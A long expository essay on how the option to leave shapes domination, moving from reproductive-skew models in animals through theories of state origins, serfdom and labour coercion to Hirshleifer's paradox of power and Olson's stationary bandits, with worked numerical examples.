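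Tug-of-war models drop the assumption that either animal controls how reproduction is divided. Both spend effort on competing, which reduces the number of young the group raises, and each gets a share that depends on its effort and strength. In the simplest version, two unrelated animals lose half of what they could have produced. The weaker one always puts in more effort, and the weaker it is, the more effort it puts in. Nonacs and Hager think these predictions clearly contradict what biologists see in real groups, and trace them to the assumption that every bit of effort is equally effective. When they replaced it with S-shaped curves, in which a little effort achieves almost nothing, some of the predictions reversed.

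The first tug-of-war models did not include the option to leave. Michael Cant and Rufus Johnstone added it in 2009 and argued that whichever animal would lose more if the group broke up should hold back to keep the other from leaving. The option to leave can therefore affect how animals behave even in a group that never agrees on a division.

### How well the models predict

Some species fit the idea that dominant animals can dominate subordinates more when the subordinates have poor prospects outside the group. Clutton-Brock (1998) gives the example of naked mole-rats, burrowing rodents in which subordinates have little chance of founding a group elsewhere and breeding is extremely unequal. Among dwarf mongooses, older subordinate females are more likely than younger ones to leave, and also more likely to breed. But they are also more likely to challenge the dominant female, so their breeding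 could reflect a threat to fight rather than a threat to leave. One study of meerkats found the opposite pattern, with older subordinates getting a smaller share of breeding although they probably had better prospects elsewhere.

Comparisons between populations also give mixed support for the concession model. In pukekos, a marsh bird, breeding was more unequal in a population where nesting alone was harder, as the model predicts, though the same conditions could have changed the size and productivity of the groups. White-winged choughs, an Australian bird, shared breeding more equally after a severe drought, although the drought had made it harder to breed independently. This is the opposite of what the model predicts from the drought alone, but the birds in each group were also less closely related afterward, which may explain the sharing because less closely related subordinates should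 demand a larger share of the breeding.

Experiments can separate these influences. In one, researchers kept cichlid fish in groups of a breeding pair and two helpers, and gave some groups extra pots to breed in. The extra pots improved the prospects for leaving but did not significantly change how the fish divided breeding. An experiment that changed a small Australian bee's options outside the group had the same result.

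Nonacs and Hager reviewed these and many other tests. Within populations, skew had no statistically significant correlation with the outside option or group productivity in 15 of 18 tests, or with relatedness in 21 of 27. Small studies can easily miss a weak effect, so these counts do not rule one out, but they make it unlikely that animals generally track each other's options and adjust the division accordingly.

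Shares below the minimum are harder to reconcile with the models. Four studies estimated whether subordinates did at least as well as they would have done alone. Moorhens apparently did, but in the other three studies, on a carpenter bee, the acorn woodpecker and several species of paper wasp, subordinates often got less than the models require. The paper wasps are particularly puzzling because in 10 of 11 populations the models correctly predicted whether wasps would cooperate. Full sisters gained enough from helping each other to accept any division, but cousins and unrelated wasps seemed to stay when they would have done better by leaving.

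One explanation is that subordinates stay for the chance to inherit the nest if the dominant dies. Counting only who is breeding at a given time leaves out the value of that chance. The carpenter bees may fit this explanation, since their subordinates do not forage. For paper wasps, by one estimate, the chance of inheriting was probably too small to make up for what unrelated subordinates lost.

Wasps may also mistake strangers for sisters. Nonacs compared two kinds of imaginary wasps. The first kind divided breeding according to how closely related they seemed to be. The second followed a simple rule of joining only apparent full sisters and letting one wasp do all the breeding. The first kind always did better, but often by a trivial amount, so natural selection may never have produced animals that bargain as carefully as the models assume.

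Biologists also disagree about what counts as a failed prediction. Some results from paper wasps at first seemed to contradict the theory, but Reeve and Keller (2001) later reinterpreted them as support in *Tests of reproductive-skew models in social insects*. Nonacs (2006), in *The rise and fall of transactional skew theory*, concluded that the darts, lunges and bites that researchers had taken for a struggle over breeding are unrelated to how wasps divide breeding among themselves. Because there are several models and researchers can choose their assumptions freely, almost any single result can fit one of the models.

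The models do better across species and populations. In 16 of 17 species of ants, bees and wasps, groups of mothers and daughters were at least as unequal as groups from a single generation. This fits the theory because a daughter who helps to raise full siblings passes on as many genes as she would by raising her own young, so she needs little or no share of the breeding to stay. But this comparison tests the effect of kinship. A comparison of 31 primate species came closer to testing the option to leave, and found that breeding was not significantly more unequal in species whose males tend to stay in the group they were born in. The evidence that the option to leave limits domination is weaker than the evidence that kinship matters, partly because few researchers have measured what a subordinate could get elsewhere.

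### Humans among the mammals

Ross, Hooper and colleagues (2023), in *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals*, compared breeding records for 80,223 people in 90 societies with data from 49 other mammal species. Their index is 0 when offspring numbers differ no more than chance would produce, and it rises as breeding becomes more unequal. Humans fell within the mammalian range. On average, breeding was less unequal among men than among males of other mammals, and the gap between the sexes was smaller in humans. Breeding was about as unequal among women as among other female mammals.

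Breeding was most unequal in both sexes among monogamous mammals, which include many cooperative breeders. In some of these species, raising young takes so much energy that a pair can hardly succeed without helpers. The concession model would predict high skew there, because a subordinate that leaves gets almost nothing. Ross and colleagues instead suggest that breeding is unequal because the resources essential for raising young are very unequally held. The sample included only eight monogamous species, so it is hard to choose between the two explanations.

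In humans, Ross and colleagues examined whether rules that impose monogamy reduce inequality among men. Inequality was not significantly lower in societies with such rules than in those that allow polygyny. But among 19 societies with more detailed data, men were more unequal where more women shared a husband. Ross and colleagues suggest that children's need for care from both parents also limits how many wives a man can support, and that neither explanation is sufficient alone. They did not measure how easily people could leave a group or a ruler, which has varied widely in human history.

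## Open land, flight and coercion in human societies

Farmers whose fields lie between a desert and the sea are in much the same position as a subordinate animal with no vacant territory to move to. Carneiro (1970) argues in *A Theory of the Origin of the State* that this predicament explains how the first states arose. He defines a state as an independent political unit of many communities, with a central government that can collect taxes, draft people for work or war, and make and enforce laws.

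Carneiro thought villages had only ever merged because war forced them to, since he could find no independent community that had given up its sovereignty without outside pressure. But people have also fought wars in many places where no state appeared, so he looked for something else the early states had in common. In the valleys of the Nile, the Tigris and Euphrates, and the Indus, in the Valley of Mexico, and in the valleys of Peru, mountains, sea or desert enclose a limited area of good farmland. He called this environmental circumscription.

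Carneiro contrasted Peru with the Amazon basin, where villages usually had all the forest they needed for their gardens. They often fought for revenge, for prestige or to capture women, but seldom for land. A defeated village could move to another part of the forest and live about as well as before. The victors had no good way to stop it, so they rarely tried to rule or tax it. Carneiro thought this pattern of fighting and fleeing had gradually spread small, independent villages across almost the whole basin.

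On the Peruvian coast, farmers lived in about 78 short, narrow valleys, each with mountains behind it, the sea in front and desert on both sides. As villages grew, they split, and the new ones took unused land until none was left. Villages probably fought over land even before they irrigated on a large scale because, according to Carneiro, people try to take their neighbours' land before they have made full use of their own. Terraces and irrigation added farmland, but demand grew faster, and wars became more frequent and intense. Defeated villagers had nowhere to go, and if the victors let them stay, they had to provide tribute, which they could do only by growing more food. Repeated conquests joined villages into chiefdoms and chiefdoms into valley-wide states, and eventually the Incas conquered all of Peru. Carneiro acknowledged that his account of the coastal valleys was largely inferred.

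Carneiro extended the theory to explain cases that did not fit. Chiefs ruled many villages along the Amazon, although forest stretched for hundreds of miles behind them. He argued that the river's fish and yearly deposits of fertile silt made its banks so much better than the forest that losers preferred to submit rather than leave. He also adopted Napoleon Chagnon's idea of social circumscription, in which neighbours block the way out. Among the Yanomamö of Venezuela, villages at the centre of the territory had less room to move than those at the edge. The central villages fought more, grew larger and had stronger headmen.

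These additions are plausible, but they make the theory harder to refute, because almost any early state had better land or closer neighbours than some place without a state.

### Measuring the way out

Schoenholzer (2018), in *Essays on State Capacity and Local Public Goods*, turned Carneiro's argument into a testable model. In the model, two groups fight over good land. The winner can drive the losers away or rule them and take tribute, but ruling requires spending on officials and enforcement. The losers stay only if what they keep after tribute is worth at least as much as what they could get by farming the land outside.

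Suppose a group can produce 10 units on the good land, and ruling the losers costs the winner 5.

| What the losers could produce outside | Most tribute they will pay | What the winner does | What the losers end up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | Drives them away | 8 |
| 6 | 4 | Drives them away | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | Rules them | 2 |

In the last row, the losers keep only as much as they could get elsewhere, like subordinates in the concession model. The model also allows for people's attachment to their land. Farmers who have dug ditches or know the soil well lose more by leaving, so a ruler can demand more from them.

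To test the model, Schoenholzer divided the world's land into squares about 28 kilometres wide at the equator. He estimated how much food each square could produce and compared it with the average for the land within about 280 kilometres. Only 60 squares contained archaeological sites from early states. Squares with a one standard deviation larger advantage over their surroundings were about 45 per cent more likely to contain such a site, even after he accounted for the quality of their own land. The association was stronger when he also accounted for ecological diversity, which might encourage trade.

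The Andean and Egyptian sites were especially circumscribed. The Maya sites were not, because the land around them was on average slightly better than their own. Schoenholzer also estimated less circumscription in the Indus Valley than archaeologists have described, perhaps because the region has become drier since its cities flourished.

Many of the 60 squares belong to the same civilisation, so they are not 60 independent tests. Dry regions may also preserve ruins better than wet ones, which would make circumscription look more important than it was. Schoenholzer's estimates account for unobserved differences between broad regions, but not for states whose remains nobody has found.

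In *Pharaoh's Cage*, Mayoral and Olsson (2026) follow ancient Egypt from 2685 to 750 BCE, which avoids comparing distant regions. They use climate records to estimate how productive the banks of the Nile and the surrounding hinterland were over time. More rain in the hinterland gave farmers somewhere else to live, and political instability rose after a delay. This fits Carneiro's argument, but rain also immediately increased military activity and pyramid building, which is not obviously what we would expect if farmers could leave more easily.

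A cross-cultural analysis by Zinkina and colleagues, in *Circumscription Theory*, is less favourable. They argue that Carneiro's later model, in which simple chiefdoms could form without wars of conquest, does not need circumscription.

Treating the remains of a state as evidence of domination is also risky. In *Historical Government*, Heldring (2025) compares eight societies that scholars commonly list among the first states and finds that their governments differed greatly. Egypt had a centralised bureaucracy. In Uruk, in southern Mesopotamia, officials seem to have acted for individual communities that coordinated through the state. A map of early states therefore includes both places where people may have been trapped and places where they may have governed themselves.

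### Grain and canals

Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022) offer another explanation in *The Origin of the State*, arguing that cereals made hierarchy possible because rulers could easily seize them. Grain ripens at a predictable time and keeps well in storage, so tax collectors know when to come and can carry it away. Cassava is harder to seize because farmers can leave it in the ground for months and dig it up as they need it, and the roots soon rot after harvest.

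Mayshar and colleagues used several datasets spanning thousands of years and concluded that growing cereals caused hierarchy, but found no similar effect of productive land in general. In the University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022), Mayshar said that hierarchy was more likely to develop in regions where cereals had a greater advantage over tubers. Mayshar and colleagues also claim that societies living on roots or tubers were about as hierarchical as societies that did not farm.

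Carneiro's contrast between Peru and Amazonia cannot show whether the ability to leave or the type of crop matters more, because Amazonian farmers had both open forest and a crop that was hard to tax, manioc (cassava). Carneiro noted that several Amazonian peoples grew large surpluses of manioc once Europeans wanted to buy it, so they had been able to produce more before then, but nobody had forced them to.

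The blog post *The Origins of States* suggests, conversely, that the link between cereals and states may be spurious. It bases this on research by David Schönholzer and Pieter François in which societies in circumscribed regions were much more likely to have food stores before they had states. But many farmers store grain, so the food stores fit the cereal theory too. A convincing test would have to compare places that differ in crops but not in how easily people could leave, and vice versa.

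Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring (2023), in *The Economic Origins of Government*, dispute the assumption that the first governments existed mainly to extract. In southern Iraq, rivers sometimes shifted course and left farmland without water. Households that had irrigated directly from the river now needed canals, which they had to build together. The dry land was also less worth robbing. When a river moved away, governments should therefore have become less likely if they arose to extract, but more likely if they arose to solve shared problems.

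The archaeological record supported the cooperative explanation. Where a river had moved away, people formed states, dug canals and paid tribute. In the American Economic Association's account, small settlements banded together through new institutions. The study follows the same region before and after a change nobody chose, which gives it a clear advantage over global comparisons. It does not show that the resulting governments stayed benign. Farmers who depend on a canal can lose their water if they disobey whoever controls it, so a government that began by serving them could still gain power over those with nowhere else to farm.

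*The Origins of States* reports findings by Schönholzer and François that also suggest difficulty leaving can encourage cooperation. Public goods such as irrigation, roads and food stores existed in 76 per cent of circumscribed societies without states, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Organised warfare was also more common in circumscribed societies. In most regions it came before the state, but in Egypt and on the Kachi Plain, in what is now Pakistan, signs of conflict between groups appear only afterwards. People who cannot leave have reason to improve where they live, and may do so before anyone conquers them.

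### Foragers who can walk away

If being unable to leave helps rulers, people who can leave easily should be hard to rule. The anthropologist James Woodburn argued this in *Egalitarian Societies* (1982), drawing on his fieldwork among the Hadza, who hunt and gather in northern Tanzania. The Hadza could move between camps without asking permission and without giving up fields or stores. Someone who disliked a bossy neighbour could move elsewhere.

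Woodburn distinguished immediate-return societies, where people eat most food soon after getting it, from delayed-return societies, where they depend on stores, herds, fields or equipment that takes a lot of work to make. Members of a delayed-return society lose more by leaving. Many peoples on the northwest coast of North America lived mainly on fish rather than crops, yet had nobles and slaves. They caught salmon at particular places on the rivers and dried it for the winter. A family that left a good fishing site gave up much of its living, so in this respect these fishing peoples resembled Peruvian farmers more than the Hadza.

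The Hadza had other protections besides mobility. Woodburn stressed that every man had weapons that could kill any other man, even while the victim slept. Hunters also had to share large game, which made it hard for anyone to build up wealth.

Christopher Boehm placed more weight on deliberate resistance. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), he surveyed reports from many small societies and found that ordinary members acted together against people who tried to dominate them. They criticised, mocked, disobeyed or deserted these people, and in extreme cases killed them. He found this behaviour in very different environments, so he doubted that ecology alone could explain equality. People who can unite against a bully may not need to flee, while those who cannot agree to resist may still be bullied even where open land is plentiful.

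The comparison of early societies supports Boehm's caution. According to *The Origins of States*, about a fifth of the societies without states had hereditary status, and it was no less common where people could easily leave. The dataset leaves out peoples who lived by fishing or herding, and archaeologists can easily miss inequality that left no rich graves. Still, the finding makes it unlikely that the ability to leave a region was enough to keep its people equal. Some people may be less free to leave than others, as when a young man can cross the mountains but his sister cannot.

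### The hills of Southeast Asia

The political scientist James Scott applied the argument about exits to whole populations in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009). He wrote about Zomia, the historian Willem van Schendel's name for the highlands from Vietnam to northeastern India. Scott argued that, until recently, many people lived there because they or their ancestors had fled the states in the valleys.

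Those states depended on wet-rice farming, which kept taxpayers and grain close to the court. They had plenty of land but few people, so rulers fought wars to capture workers, and their subjects fled from taxes, forced labour, conscription and epidemics. Sending soldiers into steep, forested country was slow and expensive. Scott interprets much of highland life as a way of keeping the state at a distance. Highlanders moved their fields often and planted root crops that an army could not easily find or carry off. They also kept flexible identities and genealogies, and he even suggests that some peoples gave up writing on purpose.

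In Scott's account, the highlanders chose their way of life, whereas older histories often describe such people as having failed to develop. Heldring finds some quantitative support for Scott's view in a global sample, where communities with states nearby were less likely to be states themselves. These communities must have known what a state was, so ignorance cannot explain the pattern. But strong neighbours might also have kept them from forming states by raiding them, breaking up their alliances or taking over the land that would have supported a larger government.

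Scott's critics accept that people fled to the hills but doubt that flight explains as much as he claims. The historian Victor Lieberman argued in 2010 that Scott exaggerated how far valley states shaped highland society and gave too little weight to seaborne trade as a source of those states' power. Highlanders also had other reasons to live as they did. For example, shifting cultivation suits steep land with thin soil, whether or not a state is trying to collect taxes there. Since few highland peoples left early written records, historians often cannot tell whether a custom began as a way to escape the state or merely made escape easier.

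People who fled to the hills to escape one powerful group could still be dominated by another. Some highland peoples had hereditary chiefs, and some raided their neighbours for slaves and sold them in the valleys.

Scott limits his argument to the period before about 1950. Roads, railways, telephones and aircraft have since made the hills much easier to govern, and lowland governments have moved large numbers of settlers into them. The hills, like the woods where wild dogs avoid lions, were a refuge only while the stronger party had little reason or ability to enter.

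### Why open land can lead to slavery

The economist Evsey Domar gave a reason to expect the opposite relation between open land and freedom. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), he argued that a society can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, but not all three at once.

Suppose a family can grow 10 units of grain on land that anyone may take, and needs 4 units to survive. A landowner who wants the family to work for him has to offer at least 10, which is everything it produces, and keeps nothing. If he can stop the family from leaving, he can pay it 4 and keep 6. Now suppose that all the land has owners and the family can earn only 4 elsewhere. The landowner can then keep 6 without stopping the family from leaving, so force is most valuable to him when the family has a better alternative.

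Domar's main example was Russia. In the sixteenth century, Russian conquests opened large areas to the south and east, and peasants left the central estates to settle there. The government relied for military service on landowners, who could not serve without peasants to support them, so it gradually restricted the peasants' right to move. The law code of 1649 allowed landowners to recover runaways however long ago they had left.

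This is a serious objection to treating a frontier as protection for the weak. In Carneiro's account of Amazonia, open land kept people free because the victors of a village war could not bring back those who fled. In Russia, the state could return runaway peasants to their landowners. Planters in the Americas also had plenty of land, and they met their demand for labour by buying people whom traders had carried across the Atlantic. Some of these people escaped into the interior. In Suriname, they founded rainforest communities that fought the Dutch colonists and won peace treaties in the 1760s.

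Domar knew that scarce labour does not always lead to bondage. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, which left survivors with more land each. English landowners tried to hold down wages and stop workers from moving, but serfdom still declined there. In much of eastern Europe, landlords later tightened their control over peasants. Domar concluded that the result depended on what governments did as well as on the amount of land.

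### What decides between higher wages and more force

Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky examined this conflict in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011). Their model begins with a worker already under an employer's control. The worker chooses how hard to work, and more effort makes a good harvest more likely. The employer can pay for success and punish failure. He can also spend money on guards or other force to make leaving less attractive, which reduces the pay the worker will accept.

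In the model's main case, the employer pays only when the harvest succeeds. Force that reduces the required pay by 1 unit saves him 0.3 units on average if the harvest succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and 0.6 units if it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Effort makes success more likely, so employers who want more effort also want to use more force. This force makes the worker produce more but leaves him worse off.

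Scarce labour has two opposite effects on coercion. When workers are few, less food reaches the market and its price rises, so each successful harvest is worth more. The employer therefore wants more effort and uses more force to get it, in line with Domar's argument. But other employers and towns may also compete for the few workers, giving them better options if they leave. Effort then costs the employer more, so he asks for less of it and gains less from force.

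The more the value of a successful harvest exceeds the worker's outside option, the more force the employer uses. If a shortage of workers raises the value of the harvest by 20 and the outside option by 10, he uses more force, but if demand from towns raises the outside option by 40 instead, he uses less. Depopulation could therefore free peasants near towns that would take them in and bind peasants where landlords returned each other's runaways.

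In *Was Domar Right?*, Alexander Klein and Sheilagh Ogilvie tested Domar's claim using 1757 data from 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia. On balance, landlords used more coercion where there was more land per worker, although the effect weakened as land became more plentiful. The comparison is useful because all the villages belonged to the same serf society, but for the same reason it cannot show whether open land would have led to serfdom if landlords had lacked the power to enforce it.

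Better opportunities elsewhere help a weaker party only if it can reach them. If those opportunities also make its labour more valuable to the stronger party, the stronger party may try harder to stop it from leaving. How much a ruler should take from people who might flee or resist is a separate question, since taking everything is rarely the most profitable policy.

### Whose frontier?

The frontiers that settlers considered open were usually other people's land. Governments and settlers often described this land as empty or unused even though its inhabitants hunted on it, farmed it or moved across it with the seasons.

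The Cherokee lands in northern Georgia were visibly settled. By the late 1820s the Cherokee Nation had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper printed in its own script. Georgia nevertheless claimed the territory, surveyed it, and in 1832 gave it away in a lottery that nearly every adult white man in the state entered. The prizes included about 18,000 lots of 160 acres and smaller lots in the gold-mining district. That same year, the United States Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but the state did not give up its claim.

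For *Shocking Behavior* (2016), the economists Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie traced families that had entered Georgia's land lottery. A winning lot was worth nearly as much as the typical Georgian's total wealth, but the winners' sons ended up no richer or more literate than the sons of men who had won nothing.

In 1835 a small group of Cherokees, without the authority of their government, signed a treaty that gave up the nation's land in the Southeast for 5 million dollars and territory west of the Mississippi. Most Cherokees opposed it. In 1838 soldiers began rounding up those who had stayed, and about 16,000 people were forced west. A common estimate is that 4,000 of them died in the camps, on the journey or soon afterwards, though historians' figures vary widely.

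The Cherokee had somewhere to go because the government had set aside land for them, but they could not choose whether to leave. Other Native nations already lived in or claimed parts of the region where the Cherokee were sent. Some Cherokees also took enslaved Black people west with them, and those people had no say in the treaty or the move.

Farther south and west, the removal of other Native nations opened land on which white planters grew cotton. Between 1790 and 1860, slaveholders and traders moved about a million enslaved people from the older states to the new cotton regions. For the enslaved people, the frontier meant separation from their families and more forced labour.

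## What it costs the stronger to take by force

People who cannot leave can still fight back, and whoever attacks them has to feed soldiers who could have been growing food. The stronger side may therefore end up with much less than everything. An animal guarding a patch of food faces a similar tradeoff, but in a war both sides also choose how much to arm, and each has to take the other's choice into account.

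The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that poorer or smaller contenders in power struggles often gain ground on richer ones. Heley (2022), in an online implementation also called *The Paradox of Power*, sets out the equations. Each side divides its resources R between productive effort E and fighting effort F, so that E + F = R. Everything the two sides produce goes into a common pool, which they divide according to how hard they fight. Side 1's share is

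p₁ = F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ)

and side 2 gets the rest. Economists call a formula of this kind a contest success function. The exponent m is the decisiveness of conflict. If one side fights twice as hard as the other, it wins two thirds of the pool when m is 1 and 94 per cent when m is 4.

In the simplest case, m is 1 and each unit of productive effort yields one unit of product. If the richer side has 140 units and the poorer has 60, each puts 50 into fighting at the Nash equilibrium. The richer side produces 90 and the poorer 10, which makes a pool of 100, and because they fight equally hard, each gets 50. The richer side ends up with 90 less than it started with, and the poorer with 10 less. Neither can do better by changing only its own effort. If the richer side put 60 into fighting, it would win 55 per cent of a pool of only 90, or about 49.

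The poorer side fights as hard as the richer because it loses less when production falls. Suppose both sides began by putting half their resources into fighting, 70 units against 30. The pool would again be 100, and they would get 70 and 30. If the poorer side then moved one more unit from production to fighting, its income would rise by about 0.4. If the richer side did so instead, its income would fall by about 0.4. Either move shrinks the pool by one unit, and the richer side bears 70 per cent of that loss. The poorer side therefore fights harder and the richer side eases off until their efforts match.

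Both sides would be better off if neither fought and each kept what it had. But under this formula, a side that puts nothing into fighting loses the whole pool to a rival that puts in anything, so neither can safely disarm first. The contest is not zero-sum, because it destroys half of the 200 units the two sides started with.

### What helps the richer side

The split is no longer equal once the poorer side holds less than a quarter of the total, because it then cannot match the richer side's fighting effort even if it stops producing altogether. With holdings of 180 and 20, for example, the poorer side puts all 20 into fighting and the richer puts in 43. The richer side ends with 94 and the poorer with 43, more than double what it started with.

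According to Hirshleifer, the richer side gains relative to the poorer only when conflict is decisive enough. The equations give these results for the original holdings of 140 and 60:

| Decisiveness (m) | Richer side's fighting effort | Poorer side's fighting effort | Richer side ends with | Poorer side ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 66 | 60 | 41 | 33 |
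| 4 | 75 | 60 | 46 | 19 |
| 8 | 75 | 60 | 56 | 9 |

The richer side starts with 2.3 times as much as the poorer, and it ends with a larger multiple only when m is close to 4 or higher. But it cannot end with more than 80, however decisive the fighting is, because the poorer side puts its whole 60 into fighting and the richer side has to put in at least as much to win.

The equations assume that both sides fight equally well, which seems a poor assumption for very unequal parties. Suppose instead that each side has 100 units, m is 1, and each unit the stronger side puts into fighting counts for 100 of the weaker side's. The stronger side then needs to put only 9 units into fighting, while the weaker puts in 91. The stronger ends with 91 units and the weaker with 9. The weaker side is nearly ruined, yet the stronger has less than the 100 it could have produced in peace, because the weaker side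 used most of its resources to fight and left little to take. The stronger would do far better if it could get the weaker to work and hand over most of what it produces.

The paradox also depends on everything being open to capture. Suppose the two sides hold 140 and 60, and each can protect half of what it produces. Each would then put only 25 into fighting, and they would end with 95 and 55. Both gain from the protection, though the richer side gains much more.

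In the full model, the two sides' work can also be complementary, so that each side's effort is worth more when the other produces too (as when countries trade). Production then has diminishing returns for a side that already does a lot of it, so the richer side gives up less by fighting. With complementarity set at s = 2 in Heley's equations and m at 1, the richer side wins about 58 per cent of the pool, which is more than half but less than the 70 per cent of resources it started with.

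Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 people, and the results supported the paradox. But the players stood to lose only a few dollars, far less than a village loses in defeat.

The paradox may also hold within groups but not between them. That is the result in *The paradox of power revisited* (Cruz and Torrens, 2019), which models groups that fight each other while their members fight over resources within each group. Hirshleifer used the paradox to explain why politics often redistributes income from rich to poor, which is a conflict within a group. The paradox may offer less protection to a small country facing a large one.

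### When anarchy lasts

Two sides that fight every year may settle into a lasting balance, or one may eliminate the other. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, defines anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above, so in this sense it is a kind of order. Hirshleifer (2009), in a book chapter of the same title, gives as examples gang warfare in Chicago during Prohibition, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals fighting over females. He distinguishes anarchy from what he calls amorphy, in which nobody holds resources long enough to defend them, as when fish in the open sea eat what they find and move on.

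The first of Hirshleifer's two conditions for anarchy to last is that extra fighting effort must bring strongly diminishing returns, meaning that decisiveness (m) must be low. Suppose two sides hold 70 and 30 per cent of the land, always put the same proportion of their resources into fighting, and divide the land again each year by the contest formula. If m is 0.5, the larger side's share falls to 60 per cent after one year and 55 after two, and continues towards half. If m is 2, its share rises to 84 per cent, then 97, then 99.9. Land won in one year provides resources for the next year's fighting, so when conflict is decisive, a small lead grows until only one side is left.

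The second condition is that each side's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. In the contest between 140 and 60, each side ends with 50. Both survive if each needs 40, but neither does if each needs 55, even though both started with more than that. Adding contenders lowers each side's income. When four equal sides start with the same total of 200 units and fight over a common pool, with m at 1, they spend three quarters of their resources on fighting and end with only 12.5 each, which may be too little to survive on.

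Anarchy can break down into amorphy or into a more organised system such as a hierarchy. A weaker party may survive the change to a hierarchy, but only under a ruler.

### When taking costs nothing

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) describes an economy in which a stronger agent can take anything a weaker one has without using up any resources. Everyone knows who is stronger than whom, and each agent can consume only a limited amount. A jungle equilibrium is a division of goods in which nobody wants to take anything that is unclaimed or that a weaker agent holds.

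We can find one by letting the strongest agent choose the best bundle of goods it can consume, then letting the second strongest choose from what remains, and so on. In one of the paper's examples, there are as many houses as agents, and each agent can live in only one. The strongest takes its favourite, and the weakest has no choice but still gets a home, because one house is left when everyone else has chosen. If tastes differ, that may even be the house it likes best.

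Suppose two agents in the jungle divide 200 units of grain. If the stronger can use only 150, the weaker keeps 50, the same amount the poorer side had left in Hirshleifer's simplest contest. If the stronger can use all 200, the weaker gets nothing. In Hirshleifer's contest, both sides want as much as they can get, but the weaker one keeps something because the stronger would lose more than it gained by taking it. In the jungle, the stronger loses nothing by taking, so the weaker agent can keep only what no stronger agent wants.

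Piccione and Rubinstein defend the limit on consumption by noting that people can physically consume only so much. They accept that the desire for wealth may have no such limit, since people also want it for status or influence, but they leave those motives out, as standard market models do. This omission matters a great deal to whether the weak are safe, because an agent that collects resources that might be useful later may never have enough.

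Under fairly standard assumptions, the jungle equilibrium is efficient, meaning that nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off. This is a weak standard, since giving everything to the strongest agent is also efficient if that agent wants it all. Piccione adds that the equilibrium can be inefficient once agents produce goods. A strong agent that is indifferent between several ways of making what it wants has no reason to choose the one that leaves most for the weak. For example, if it can build equally well with stone or timber, it may use up the timber that a weaker agent needs for fuel, leaving that agent cold without benefiting anyone.

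The jungle model assumes that the strong can take things without suffering any losses. Rubinstein defends this assumption by arguing that when both sides know who would win, the stronger can persuade the weaker to hand over its goods without a fight. Richter and Rubinstein (2024), in a book chapter also called *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, add that power can take softer forms, such as seniority or the ability to persuade. But a threat can replace a fight only as long as the weaker party believes it cannot inflict heavy losses on the stronger. The model also leaves out alliances, and several weak agents together may be able to inflict losses greater than what the stronger would gain by robbing them.

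Hirshleifer's contest model is therefore the better guide when the weaker side can impose real losses, and the jungle model is better otherwise. As the gap in fighting ability widens, the weaker party's protection depends less on how much the stronger party would lose by using force and more on what the stronger party wants.

### Why a lasting ruler leaves something

A stronger party that could take everything may still leave part of it if it wants more next year. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) distinguishes roving bandits from stationary ones. Roving bandits take whatever they find, because anything they leave will go to the next gang. People who expect to be robbed have little reason to plant or build, so there is soon hardly anything to steal. A stationary bandit keeps the others out and takes a regular share as a tax. Olson's example was Feng Yuxiang, an early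 twentieth-century Chinese warlord who used his army to suppress thieves. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the roving bands.

Suppose villagers would produce 100 units of grain if they could keep it all, and one unit less for every percentage point of tax.

| Tax rate | Villagers produce | Ruler takes | Villagers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 64 |
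| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A ruler who cares only about revenue sets the rate at 50 per cent. If he had been taking 80 per cent, cutting the rate to 50 would benefit both him and the villagers. A further cut to 20 per cent would give the villagers another 39 units but reduce his revenue by 9, so he stops at 50.

The ruler also has a reason to make his subjects more productive, which Olson calls an encompassing interest. If he takes half of everything, he gains by paying for a canal as long as it costs less than half of the extra grain it brings. A stationary bandit keeps order for the same reason, since theft by anyone else reduces what he can collect.

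The ruler's restraint depends on how long he expects to rule. Suppose the villagers have just harvested 50 units. He can take 25 now and 25 in each later year he stays in power, or he can seize all 50 and get nothing afterwards. Taxing gains him more only if his chance of staying in power from each year to the next is above one half. A ruler who expects to fall soon behaves like a roving bandit, so rivals who threaten him may unintentionally make life worse for his subjects.

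A ruling group takes less if its members also earn a living from the economy they tax, whether or not they care about anybody else. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, prove that a self-interested majority redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would, and redistributes nothing if it earns a large enough share of the market income. In the village example, the best tax for a group that earned a quarter of the income would be about 33 per cent, and for a group that earned half it would be zero.

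Poverty, like distance, can keep some of the weak from being ruled at all. In Olson's account, hunter-gatherer bands had little incentive to enslave one another because people produced too little to make subjugating them worthwhile.

Olson's theory leaves open how one bandit comes to monopolise theft. A possible answer from Hirshleifer's model is that decisive fighting lets a small lead grow until only one side remains. A technology that makes conquest easier could therefore replace many weak bandits with one strong ruler. His subjects might be safer from robbery, but they could no longer play him off against rivals.

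The blog post *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006) questions whether lasting rulers behave like profit-maximising businesses, and gives Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Both ruled for decades, and their policies led to famines that killed millions of people. Olson's argument describes what a ruler would do if he wanted revenue and understood how to get it. An interest in revenue doesn't protect subjects from a ruler who values control over them more than their output, or who is badly wrong about farming.

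Even when Olson's theory holds, the ruler still dominates the villagers. They keep half their grain because that rate suits him, and if he found a way to farm the land without them, he would lose nothing by letting them starve. A ruler who needs his subjects' work can also keep them from leaving. In the winter of 1932–33, the Soviet government took grain from starving villages in Ukraine and ordered the police to stop peasants from leaving in search of food.

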